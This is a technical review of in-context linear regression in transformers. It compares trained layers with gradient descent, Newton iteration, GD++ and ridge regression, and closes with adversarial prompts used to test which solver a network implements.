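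However, the gradient descent trend adds little to the Newton trend, because the spectral filters make it possible to predict the gradient descent step counts fairly well from the Newton iteration counts alone. After k iterations from M = αS, with a typical α, Newton iteration has recovered at least 63% of the solution in every direction whose eigenvalue is more than about 1/√(2^k) of the largest. Gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue reaches the same point after about √(2^k) steps. Twenty Newton iterations therefore correspond to about 1,000 gradient steps, and 21 to about 1,450. In the heatmaps, layer 9 matches 900 to 1,300 gradient steps and layer 12 matches 1,250.

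The rows of the main gradient descent heatmap jump from 1 step to 50 and then continue in fifties. Layers 5 and 6 match 8 and 10 Newton iterations, or about 16 and 32 gradient steps by the same estimate, and both step counts fall between the first two rows. The heatmap for induced weights has the same rows, and there the third layer scores 0.771 with one gradient step and 0.772 with fifty, so the best match probably lies between them. Newton iteration scores 0.872 at that layer, but some or all of its lead could be due to the missing rows. Fu and colleagues base their case for exponential growth in the middle layers not on the main heatmap but on a plot of error similarity with gradient steps on a logarithmic scale, where they find a straight line.

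### What the matched counts depend on

Each matched count is the number of steps that maximizes error similarity, but the similarity curve is often almost flat. At layer 9, the similarity with gradient descent is 0.983 after 400 steps and 0.986 anywhere from 900 to 1,300 steps, so a change in the third decimal can double or triple the matched count. For Newton iteration, the curve is flat over fewer steps, but at layer 8 it is still too flat to distinguish 16 iterations from 19.

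The figure of three iterations per layer also depends on the network. In the version with one head per layer, the best-matching numbers of Newton iterations are 9 for layer 7, 13 for layer 9 and 19 to 21 for layer 12. This is roughly two iterations per layer, and the trend continues almost to the end instead of stopping at layer 9. Fu and colleagues found that a 24-layer network also converges at a faster-than-linear rate, so the rate seems robust to changes in the architecture even though the number of iterations per layer varies.

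The Newton iteration is also an arbitrary unit. Three Newton iterations equal one step of the eighth-order method in the family that Giannou and colleagues describe. A network that matches Newton's method at three iterations per layer therefore matches the eighth-order method at one step per layer, with identical scores. Step matching can't distinguish between these descriptions, because a linear trend for one member of the family implies a linear trend for all of them.

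The numbers of conjugate gradient steps that best match layers 3 to 8 are about 1, 2, 4, 7, 12–18 and 24–34. They roughly double with each layer, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer converges faster than conjugate gradient. The counts above 20 partly reflect accuracy that the conjugate gradient run must have lost, probably through rounding. In exact arithmetic, the method solves a problem with 20 features in at most 20 steps, but in the heatmap its similarity with the last layer still rises from 0.987 at step 20 to 0.994 at step 36.

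A similar problem affects the comparison with BFGS, which estimates the inverse of S from successive gradients. Fu and colleagues find a linear match between BFGS and layers 6 to 11, which is why they claim only "some second-order method". However, BFGS is known to produce exactly the same estimates as conjugate gradient on a least-squares problem if it starts from the identity matrix and uses the best step length at every step. Under those conditions, a network couldn't match BFGS linearly while outpacing conjugate gradient. The different trends must come from the rule for step lengths, the starting matrix or rounding error. These implementation details are therefore enough to change whether the rate argument rules out a solver.

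### Ill-conditioned, noisy and non-linear problems

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with features whose covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, giving a condition number of 100. The matrix's eigenvectors were chosen at random for each prompt, so the transformer couldn't learn in advance the directions in which gradient descent converges slowly. The transformer's accuracy was close to that of 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to reach it. They argue that a 12-layer transformer could not implement so many gradient updates.

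This strengthens the case against the transformer taking one gradient step per layer but does less to distinguish the two fitted solvers. The best error similarity at layer 12 is 0.988 for Newton iteration and 0.986 for gradient descent. The gradient descent score comes from 3,000 steps, the last row of the heatmap, where it was still rising slowly. At layer 7, gradient descent scores higher, at 0.984 to 0.982. The best weight similarities at layer 12 are 0.935 for Newton iteration and 0.933 for gradient descent, both about 0.04 lower than on the original problem.

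The test also changes the problem less than the condition numbers suggest. If gradient descent's step count grew in proportion to the condition number of the covariance, it would rise a hundredfold, but the step count matched to layer 12 rises only from 1,250 to 3,000 or more. One reason is that the original experiment already contained ill-conditioned problems. When a prompt has about as many examples as features, the smallest eigenvalue of S is close to zero even if all features have equal variance. Averages over prompts of 1 to 40 examples include such cases.

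Fu and colleagues also tested the network with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the answers, which made the endpoint a ridge solution. The number of Newton iterations needed to match each layer again grew linearly with depth, while the number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially.

They also tried problems with answers generated by a small neural network with one hidden layer. The matching number of gradient steps again grew exponentially with depth, though when the small network used tanh, only the few layers after the transformer's fifth showed this trend. The similarities with gradient descent were much lower than in linear regression. No formula based on S and b solves these problems, so the transformer can't be solving them by Newton iteration for the inverse of S. The fast convergence therefore can't be unique to that iteration.

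### A construction with k + 8 layers

Fu and colleagues support the experiments by proving, by construction, that a transformer with k + 8 layers can compute exactly k Newton iterations. In each iteration, a layer's attention part changes the vector Mx_j to (M − ½MSM)x_j, and its feed-forward part doubles the result, which gives the Newton update.

With this construction, a 12-layer transformer computes four Newton iterations. The 21 iterations that match the trained network's last layer would need 29 layers. Four iterations also describe that layer poorly, with a weight similarity of 0.846 compared with 0.974 for the best match. The theorem shows that the number of layers need only grow linearly with the number of iterations, but the trained network can't be using this construction to run 21 iterations.

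The construction also differs from the trained network in its attention. The layers that perform the iterations use ReLU instead of softmax and attend to all positions in the prompt, whereas the trained network uses softmax and each position attends only to earlier ones. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to this restricted attention for prompts with many more examples than features. They leave the analysis of shorter prompts open because errors could accumulate.

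The shortfall from 21 to 4 doesn't mean that 12 layers are too few to reach the observed accuracy because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the same design can compute other combinations of powers of S with different coefficients. After four Newton iterations, M contains powers up to S³¹, and other coefficients for the same powers may recover the slow directions better than Newton's do. The conjugate gradient counts fit this possibility. Doubling the number of conjugate gradient steps doubles the highest power of S in the estimate. One Newton iteration per layer would also double that power, while three would multiply it by eight. The trained network could therefore be computing a polynomial in S that neither Newton iteration nor conjugate gradient produces.

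The starting value that Fu and colleagues give for the Newton runs, α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, needs correcting for anyone who wants to reproduce them. Because ‖SSᵀ‖ is the square of the largest eigenvalue of S, the residual along the corresponding eigenvector starts at 1 − 2 = −1. The first iteration squares it to 1, where it stays, so the method never recovers anything in that direction. Giannou and colleagues give the convergence condition as a strict inequality, which requires α to be smaller than this value. The reported similarities would be hard to explain if the runs had used exactly the stated value.

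Two further checks in the paper are equally consistent with Newton iteration and with other algorithms. In one, the network matched least squares with a hidden state of 32 or 64 numbers but failed with smaller ones, in line with the theorem's requirement that the width grow with the number of features. Gradient descent would also fail if the hidden state were too narrow, because it has to store a vector of 20 weights. In the other, the network's induced weights lay close to the span of the examples' x vectors, so they were nearly a weighted sum of those vectors. Every estimate from gradient descent or conjugate gradient lies in this span if the method starts from zero, and so does the ridge solution.

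### Untrained language models as a baseline

A similarity score is easier to interpret if we know what a network that hasn't learned the task would score. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) measured this baseline for language models in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They re-examined a claim by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal states in the same way as fine-tuning on those examples would. "Gradient descent" here means fine-tuning, which updates the model's own parameters, over a billion of them, rather than solving a small regression problem inside the network.

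Deutch and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on six text-classification datasets. For each test question, they recorded the output of every attention layer in three conditions: without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the examples. They subtracted the output without examples from each of the other two and calculated the cosine between the resulting changes. They repeated this with untrained models, which have random weights and can't learn from examples in a prompt.

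Averaged over the five datasets with results for both, the trained models scored 0.086 and the untrained ones 0.088, so the similarity this measure detects can't come from a learned algorithm. A second measure, based on changes in the attention weights, gave 0.22 for trained models and 0.15 for untrained ones. Most of that difference comes from one dataset, where the scores were 0.31 and 0.05. The finding that untrained models score as high as trained ones is therefore firm for the first measure but less so for the second.

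Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original version of the first measure, which rescaled each state to unit length before subtracting. Suppose z is the state without examples, and r and r′ are two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as z and perpendicular to it. The states z + r and z + r′ are then twice as long as z, so after rescaling, their differences from z are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. The shared −z term gives these differences a cosine of 1/4. In the experiments, the trained models averaged 0.187 on this measure, which is lower than the score for two random changes of this size.

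They then proposed a variant of fine-tuning that updates each layer using only a prediction read off at that layer. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, but the ordinary gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers after it. The variant raised the average score on the first measure, without rescaling, from 0.102 to 0.167, and the score for changes in attention from 0.267 to 0.336. The score on the original attention measure, which compares the attention weights themselves rather than their changes, fell from 0.435 to 0.283. Which version of gradient descent fits better therefore depends on the measure, as it does for gradient descent and Newton iteration in the regression experiments.

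These results do not carry over directly to regression, where the scores are close to 1 and the solvers are much simpler, but the regression experiments need the same kind of control. Fu and colleagues compare their transformers with a trained LSTM, which tests whether other architectures learn the same thing but not how much similarity arises without learning. The first two layers of their transformers can serve as a rough control because they have not yet made progress on the task. In the one-head network, both layers have an error similarity of about 0.95 with one gradient step, but their weight similarities with that step are 0.001 and 0.119. By this check, induced weights are the more trustworthy measure, and gradient descent fits the later layers slightly better than Newton iteration on that measure.

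### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite the comparison as evidence for second-order methods, though sometimes for a weaker claim than the original. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) credits Fu and colleagues with empirical and constructive evidence that transformers "can realize" Newton-type methods. The k + 8 construction is enough to support that claim about what the architecture can do. The 2023 abstract made the stronger claim that transformers learn to implement such methods.

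In 2025, Liu and colleagues considered it unclear whether claims of this kind apply to ordinary transformers. Most of the theory concerns simplified networks with linear attention over the whole prompt, whereas standard transformers have softmax attention restricted to earlier positions, as well as feed-forward layers and normalisation. The evidence for standard transformers consists of convergence rates that resemble those of iterative algorithms.

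Two studies from 2026, both on regression with a single feature and an intercept, show that gradient descent can match a network that has a different explanation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* constructs a transformer to compute the closed-form solution and shows that its output also approximately agrees with two steps of gradient descent. The designers know what the network computes because they chose its weights.

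*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* compares gradient descent with a trained network whose average squared error is 0.000058. Four gradient steps give a comparable error if the step size is 0.5, a value picked because it works. According to the paper, the network probably does not run these four steps, because a known construction for gradient descent would need a larger network than the one trained. This argument uses the network's size, which step matching ignores. It only rules out the known construction, though, and a more compact one may exist. The same is true of Fu and colleagues' construction, which would need 29 layers for 21 Newton iterations.

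A third approach analyses how training changes the weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies classification, where the candidate algorithm is gradient descent with each gradient rescaled to a standard length. One step of its proof treats the training loss as a function of two constants and shows that the loss has only one stationary point within a bounded range, so training that stays in this range can converge to only one pair of constants. Such a proof can identify a network's update without comparing predictions, but only if the network is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

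## Linear-attention transformers described as both gradient descent and a second-order method

In a transformer without softmax, we can write each layer's update as a short formula and read the formula's constants off the trained weights. This gives us evidence about the algorithm that layerwise predictions can't provide. Several groups have arrived at the same formula this way. Some call it a variant of gradient descent and others call it a second-order method related to Newton iteration, and both descriptions are correct.

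### One layer as one gradient step

An attention layer updates the vector e_j at position j by adding a weighted sum of contributions from other positions. The weight of position i comes from a dot product between a "key" computed from e_i and a "query" computed from e_j. In ordinary attention, the softmax then makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. Linear attention uses the dot products as they are:

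e_j ← e_j + P Σᵢ W_V eᵢ (W_K eᵢ)ᵀ(W_Q e_j)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, put each example into one vector e = (x, y), with a zero in place of the unknown answer. They then found matrices that make this layer perform a gradient step. Starting from w = 0, and with semicolons separating the rows, the matrices are:

- W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], which keeps x and discards y.
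- W_V = [0 0; 0 −1], which keeps −y and discards x.
- P = ηI, which sets the step size.

If the sum runs over the examples only, the layer leaves every x unchanged and subtracts η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀx_j = ηbᵀx_j from y_j. One gradient step from zero gives w = ηb, so the subtracted term is the new prediction wᵀx_j. Each example now holds its residual yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ, and the final position holds minus the prediction. A second layer with the same matrices takes the next gradient step, because Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)xᵢ = b − Sw, which is the negative gradient at w.

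Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3, and η = 0.1. Then b = 10, so the first layer gives w = 1, replaces the answers 2 and 4 with the residuals 1 and 2, and writes −3 at the final position. The second layer computes Σ yx = 5 from the residuals, which adds 0.5 to w and changes the final entry to −4.5. Further layers would bring this entry closer to −6, the negative of the correct answer.

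von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on noise-free prompts with 10 examples and 10 features, then compared it with the constructed layer on 10,000 new prompts. They tuned only the constructed layer's step size. The two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the derivatives of the predictions with respect to x.

They also compared the weights, since different algorithms could still produce this agreement. The layer's output depends only on the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves it unchanged. After correcting for this freedom, they averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent when given larger inputs than it had seen in training and when applied 50 times in a row with damped updates.

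Ahn and colleagues proved that one preconditioned gradient step is the best a single linear-attention layer can do on this kind of task. If the covariance of the features has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and the prompt has n examples, the best preconditioner multiplies the average gradient along direction i by

1 / ((1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n).

For 20 examples and covariance eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, the two factors are 0.90 and 6.25. With unlimited examples they would be 1 and 10, the eigenvalues of the inverse covariance. The second term in the denominator therefore shortens the step most in low-variance directions, where a short prompt is least informative. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, and the layer performs plain gradient descent.

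### Deeper networks and GD++

With two or more layers, trained networks generally predict better than gradient descent with one step per layer. The matrices above leave x unchanged, but the same layer can also change x while taking a gradient step on the answers. If W_V has I in its upper-left block and P has −γI there, the layer replaces every x, including the new one, with (I − γS)x. Von Oswald and colleagues call this algorithm GD++.

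"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" first tested GD++ on a two-layer network that applies the same weights twice. GD++ has only one more parameter than gradient descent, γ, and its predictions matched the network's almost perfectly. Averaging the trained and constructed weights didn't raise the loss here either. In a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer, GD++ with its own η and γ for each layer again matched the predictions, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The paper suggests that scaling ambiguities interact across layers and that a better correction might remove the problem. For the deeper network, the evidence from weights is therefore weaker than the evidence from predictions.

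Changing the inputs helps because it changes the next layer's regression problem. The matrix S becomes (I − γS)S(I − γS), so an eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.3, the eigenvalue 1 becomes 0.7² = 0.49, and the eigenvalue 0.1 becomes 0.1 × 0.97² ≈ 0.094. The large eigenvalue shrinks by about half while the small one hardly changes, so the condition number falls from 10 to about 5.2. Gradient descent then converges at more similar rates in the two directions.

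If γ is too large, the method deletes useful information, because an eigenvalue equal to 1/γ becomes zero. Von Oswald and colleagues read γ off the weights of trained two-layer networks and found 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples and 0.029 for prompts with 100. More examples make the eigenvalues of S larger, so γ has to be smaller. All the eigenvalues they measured were below 1/γ.

### Preconditioners learned by deeper networks

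Ahn and colleagues also studied deeper networks, but their theorems for these are weaker. When the layers could update only the answers, each layer had a fixed preconditioner. They proved that some choices of preconditioners proportional to the inverse covariance of the features bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. When the layers could also change the inputs, the corresponding solutions combine inverse-covariance preconditioning with a GD++ transformation of the inputs. If the features are independent with equal variance, the algorithm is exactly GD++.

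Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several points with zero gradient, and such a point may not be the best solution. They therefore trained three-layer networks on problems with five features to see where training leads. The loss fell almost to zero in both versions, and the learned preconditioners approached multiples of the inverse covariance. The preconditioners' distance from multiples of the identity stayed constant, which rules out plain gradient descent for these networks.

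GD++ uses the same constant γ for every prompt, but its transformation I − γS depends on the prompt's own S. The objection that a fixed preconditioner can't adapt to each prompt therefore does not apply to it.

The term "preconditioned gradient descent" also covers updates that do not resemble gradient descent. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed a two-layer linear transformer with two features and the same weights in both layers. For prompts with fewer than 15 examples, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient along each axis, but with 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient. Rotation can help. For example, if S has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, two gradient steps of size 1 leave a quarter of the error in each direction, while two steps with the preconditioner [1 −0.577; 0.577 1] leave none.

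### The convergence rate of GD++

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can reach accuracy ε in O(log κ + log log 1/ε) steps, where κ is the condition number of S. Newton iteration has the same rate, which they offer as a plausible explanation for Fu and colleagues' finding that transformers resemble second-order methods.

The proof sets γ so that γ times the largest eigenvalue is 1/3 at every layer. While κ is large, each layer reduces it by at least a constant factor, which accounts for the log κ term. Once κ is close to 1, each layer roughly squares the remaining excess κ − 1, which accounts for the log log 1/ε term. When all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a single gradient step almost solves the problem.

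The table shows the condition number after each layer for the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, under two settings of γ. In both settings, γ is adjusted at every layer so that its product with the largest eigenvalue stays constant.

| γ × largest eigenvalue | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 | 4.76 | 2.44 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 1.005 | 1.00002 |
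| 0.3 | 10 | 5.21 | 2.87 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With the product at 0.3, each late layer reduces the excess by a factor of only about 7, so convergence is linear. Two networks with the same form of update can therefore converge at different rates because one constant differs slightly.

The theorem shows that suitable constants exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained a separate GD++ model at each depth on noise-free prompts with 20 examples and 10 features. The loss was 10⁻⁴ with four layers, 10⁻⁷ with five, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with six and 3 × 10⁻¹² with seven. If each layer squared the error, a loss of 10⁻⁴ would fall to about 10⁻⁸ after one more layer and 10⁻¹⁶ after two. The measured decrease is closer to a large constant factor per layer, although rounding error could explain some of the shortfall at the greatest depths.

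The proof also shows that the rate determines little about the layerwise predictions. In its construction, every layer but the last only transforms the inputs, and the last takes a single gradient step, so the network would predict zero at every layer before the last. The trained networks of Ahn and colleagues instead update their predictions at every layer, with small steps at first and larger ones later, when the inputs are better conditioned.

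### The same formula as gradient descent and as a second-order method

Let H be the product of all the input transformations so far, so that each x has become Hx. The next gradient step changes the prediction by η Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)(Hxᵢ)ᵀ(Hx). In terms of the original inputs, this is

w ← w − ηH²(Sw − b).

GD++ is preconditioned gradient descent with A = ηH². As the layers equalise the eigenvalues of HSH, H² approaches a multiple of the inverse of S, so the same formula is also a second-order method. Newton iteration has the same form, with M in place of ηH². The arithmetic of GD++ can therefore be described as gradient descent or as a second-order method, and neither description is more correct.

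The lower bound in Fu and colleagues' rate argument does not rule out GD++ either, because it applies to methods that use only gradients of the original problem. GD++ takes each gradient step on a problem that earlier layers have changed.

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted the same update from trained networks but proposed the name EAGLE for it. One of their two objections to calling it gradient descent is that gradient descent adjusts a parameter, while the network only transforms data and nothing in its training refers to a parameter. However, they also give an equivalent version of the algorithm that updates an explicit weight matrix and produces the same prediction at every layer, so measuring the predictions could not distinguish the two versions.

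Lutz and colleagues also object that the update is closer to the Newton–Schulz method. If γ times the largest eigenvalue of S is 1/3 and we rescale the inputs after each layer so that this eigenvalue returns to 1, the update becomes x ← ½(3I − S)x. They correctly identify this as a Newton–Schulz iteration, but the name covers more than one formula. The iteration M ← 2M − MSM approximates the inverse of S. The iteration in GD++ makes H approximate the inverse square root of S, and the prediction applies H twice, once to the examples and once to the new x.

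The two iterations also make slightly different predictions. A Newton step squares E, the fraction of the solution still missing in a given direction, while one GD++ transformation changes it to E²(3 + E)/4, as measured by taking a single gradient step at the end. For the eigenvalue 0.1 in the example, four Newton iterations from M = I recover 0.815 of the solution, while four transformations and a gradient step recover 0.919. Because the methods have the same rate up to constants but hold different intermediate quantities, they can be distinguished by their weights but not by their rate.

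### What the weights add

Lutz and colleagues show how to get from trained weights to a formula. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix. In-context regression is a special case in which the known blocks hold the examples and the new x, and the missing block is the unknown answer. After training, they took these steps:

1. They removed attention heads, and found that reducing eight heads per layer to one had little effect on the error.
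2. They set small entries of the weight products to zero and replaced the remaining entries with a few shared values, checking that the network still worked.
3. They found that both products were almost diagonal, with only three distinct constants per layer, and multiplied out the layer's formula with these constants.
4. They ran the resulting algorithm alongside the network and compared the full hidden states after every layer.

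The mean squared difference per entry between the network and the algorithm never exceeded 0.0006, though this is not negligible next to the trained network's own mean squared error of about 0.001. This is a stronger test than matching predictions because it also covers the transformed inputs, and an algorithm that stored Newton's M instead would fail it. The same update appeared when the data was split across several attention heads, and when the rank of the attention matrices was restricted and a random projection added.

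The weights also predict behaviour outside the training distribution. The trained constants correspond to γ ≈ 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S in a typical training batch, not the 1/3 that the convergence proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover them. If a prompt has an unusually large eigenvalue λ, 1 − γλ can fall below −1, and the transformation then enlarges the corresponding direction instead of shrinking it. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss, typically when the inputs were unusually large, and interpret them as failures of the learned solver to converge. Newton iteration with a starting value chosen for each prompt would not have this weakness.

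The approach works because a linear-attention layer's output is a cubic polynomial in its inputs, with the weight products as coefficients. Knowing these products is therefore enough to calculate the update for every possible prompt, including untested ones. Many different weight matrices give the same products, but the layer computes the same output with any of them.

The extracted formula still depends on the training task. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on prompts with different noise levels, up to a standard deviation of 5. GD++ had an error 0.344 above that of the best ridge solution, compared with 0.047 for networks with unrestricted weights. The unrestricted networks can also use the answers to change the inputs and rescale the answers themselves, which in effect lets them take smaller steps when the noise is high. Networks with diagonal weight matrices had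 the same excess error as the unrestricted networks, but Vladymyrov and colleagues believe the two compute different things.

### Softmax, normalisation and feed-forward layers

Standard transformers lack this simple structure because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole prompt, so a layer's update is no longer a polynomial with the weight products as coefficients. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a softmax layer with one attention head could not match a single gradient step. For small z, the exponential in the softmax is about 1 + z, and the constant 1 adds an unwanted offset to every attention weight. A second head can subtract this offset. In a trained layer with two heads, the off-diagonal entries of the two heads' weight products had opposite signs and almost cancelled. This layer matched gradient descent better than the one-head layer did, but not as well as linear attention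 did.

Feed-forward layers are non-linear, so they can change the inputs and answers in ways that the attention weights do not reveal. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with feed-forward layers and linear attention, and its predictions still closely resembled those of GD++. But without a formula for each layer, the evidence again comes only from comparing predictions.

The number of layers can also differ from the number of gradient steps. When von Oswald and colleagues gave each x and its y separate positions in the prompt, as Garg and colleagues do, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. During training, the first layer became sensitive to the next position in the prompt, which suggests that it copies each y to the position of its x.

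Normalisation makes further algorithms possible. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses it to divide. With one feature and an intercept, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so the constructed network makes that standard deviation proportional to the variance of x. Two layers are then enough to approximate the closed-form solution.

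To check whether training finds this mechanism, the study trained the same small architecture ten times, with new data and new initial weights each time. It then measured the correlation between the factor by which the second layer's normalisation multiplies its input and the reciprocal of the variance of x. All ten networks predicted well, with average squared errors between 0.0006 and 0.0027, but the correlation was above 0.9 in only two. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, and another had one of about zero. A low correlation rules out the constructed mechanism only where the study looked for it, since a network could perform the division elsewhere or approximate it differently.

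## Ridge regression, and prompts on which the candidates disagree

The textbook method that best matches a trained transformer depends on the network's size and on the noise in the data. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) found that the shallowest networks best matched one gradient step, slightly deeper ones matched ridge regression, and the deepest matched least squares. But on ordinary prompts, any well-trained network should resemble ridge or least squares, whatever it does internally. Later studies therefore turned to prompts on which the candidates give different answers.

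### The best match by depth, width and noise

Akyürek and colleagues measured the match in two ways. The first, squared prediction difference, is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions for a new x. The second is the squared distance between the network's induced weights and the method's weights. Unlike a cosine, this distance also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors. Fu and colleagues later used induced weights as well.

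The main network had 16 layers, 4 attention heads and hidden states of 512 numbers. Its prompts contained 40 noise-free examples with 8 features each. At almost every prompt length, it was within 0.01 of least squares on both measures, after division by the dimension. Nearest neighbours, a single gradient step and one pass of online gradient descent all matched the network less closely. With fewer than 8 examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the network's predictions agreed with those of the smallest one, which is also the one least squares chooses.

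Akyürek and colleagues then varied the size of the network, still without noise:

| Layers | Best-matching method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Width had a similar effect. Hidden states of 16 numbers were enough to come close to ridge regression with 8 features, and 32 numbers were enough with 16 features.

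These phases depend on the choice of methods to compare, and the comparison included gradient descent with only one step. There is no statistical reason to shrink the weights when the data have no noise, so the ridge-like shrinkage in networks with 2 to 4 layers probably comes from limited computation. Stopping gradient descent after a few steps shrinks the weights in nearly the same way, so the "ridge" phase could equally be early-stopped gradient descent.

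None of the candidates fits the network's predictions exactly on short prompts. Least squares, ridge and gradient descent all predict wᵀx, a linear function of the new x, but Akyürek and colleagues found that with few examples the network's predictions were not purely linear.

### Why well-trained networks resemble ridge

Suppose that each component of the true w is normally distributed with mean zero and variance τ², and that each answer contains normal noise of variance σ². Given the examples, the probability density of w is proportional to

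exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² − ‖w‖²/2τ²).

The posterior density of w is largest where ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² is smallest, which is the ridge solution with penalty σ²/τ². The density is normal, so its peak is also its mean, and predicting with the mean minimizes expected squared error. Ridge with this penalty is therefore Bayes-optimal. For example, if τ² = 1 and the only data point is x = 1, y = 2, the best weight is 1.6 when σ² = 0.25 and 1 when σ² = 1.

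Let r be this ridge prediction and f the prediction of any network. Because r is the mean of y given the prompt, the network's expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

E(f − y)² = E(r − y)² + E(f − r)².

The first part is the same for every network, and the second is the squared difference between the network's prediction and ridge's. On training-like prompts, this squared difference therefore equals the network's loss minus the lowest possible loss. A close match with ridge shows that training went well, but not which solver the network uses. Without noise, r becomes the least-squares prediction with the smallest weights, which explains the match for deep networks.

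Akyürek and colleagues varied σ² and τ² in the noisy case and found that the penalty that best fitted the network was σ²/τ² for every combination. They also proved that transformers can compute ridge in at least two ways. One construction runs gradient descent on the penalised error and needs a hidden state whose size is proportional to the number of features. The other uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix one example at a time, and needs a hidden state whose size is proportional to the square of that number. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs a transformer that approximates ridge to any precision, and shows that logarithmically many layers are enough for near-optimal linear regression.

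### Changing the scale of the prompt

The equation above covers only prompts drawn in the same way as in training. The training loss does not depend on the network's predictions for other prompts, so those predictions can reveal more about what it learned. But not all of these prompts distinguish the solvers. The table shows how each solver's prediction changes if we multiply all the answers in the prompt by 10, or all the x vectors (including the new one) by 10.

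| Method | Answers × 10 | All x vectors × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | × 10 | Unchanged |
| Newton iteration, starting value scaled to S | × 10 | Unchanged |
| Ridge, fixed penalty | × 10 | As if the penalty were 100 times smaller |
| One gradient step, fixed size | × 10 | × 100 |
| Many gradient steps, fixed size | × 10 | Typically diverges |

Making the answers ten times larger can't distinguish between these methods, because every method's error would grow tenfold and its squared error a hundredfold. But it does test all of them at once. Liu and colleagues measured a 10⁸-fold increase in a transformer, so the network was not running any of these methods exactly.

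The failure may come from the output step instead of the solver, though. A network with GPT-2's design rescales its last hidden state to a standard size before the linear readout, which puts a fixed upper limit on its predictions. Even with a perfect solver in its middle layers, it would fail once the correct answers exceeded that limit.

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found that transformers fail to generalise across several shifts in the prompt distribution that least squares would handle. Inputs from the training distribution also gave the hidden states a characteristic spectrum that unfamiliar inputs did not, and the strength of this spectral pattern was highly correlated with low loss. These results are good evidence against least squares as a description of the network on all prompts. They are weaker evidence against gradient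 descent with a fixed step size, which also fails when the x vectors become too large.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) leaves this kind of test open because it used only new x values from the training distribution. It lists unfamiliar x values as a subject for further work.

### Attacks designed for one solver and tried on another

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) searched for prompts that mislead a particular network, instead of choosing a shift in advance. In a hijacking attack, the attacker alters a few examples so that the network predicts a chosen false value. If two systems compute the same function, an attack on one must also work on the other.

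For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with a new x of 3, the correct answer is 6, and one gradient step of size 0.1 predicts 3. An attacker can make that step predict 9 by changing the second answer from 4 to 14. On the altered prompt, two gradient steps predict 13.5 and least squares predicts 18, so the attack reaches its target only for one gradient step, the method it was designed for.

Anwar and colleagues proved that such an attack always exists for a one-layer linear transformer, which performs one gradient step. Altering one example is enough to produce any prediction. They then trained standard GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 16 layers on prompts with 20 features and 40 noise-free examples. For each attack, they set a few examples to zero, then adjusted them with 100 steps of gradient descent to move the prediction toward the false target. They averaged the results over 1,000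 prompts and used three random seeds for each design.

They made three comparisons:

- **Between seeds.** Attacks that altered the x vectors of three examples transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers that differed only in their random seed. Transfer became progressively worse as the networks grew. Attacks that altered seven answers showed the same pattern.
- **From one gradient step.** Attacks computed from the formula for one gradient step hit their target almost exactly on trained linear transformers. On standard transformers of every depth tested, they spoiled the prediction without moving it to the target.
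- **To and from least squares.** The further the false target was from the truth, the more the transformers and least squares disagreed. When the attack altered x vectors, the disagreement was much larger if the attack had been designed against the transformer than if it had been designed against least squares. When it altered answers, only the networks with 12 and 16 layers showed this asymmetry.

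The second comparison rules out a single gradient step for these networks, but not several. As the small example shows, the attack would also fail against a network that took one gradient step per layer. No attack could distinguish Newton iteration from gradient descent with the equivalent number of steps, because the two give the same predictions on every prompt.

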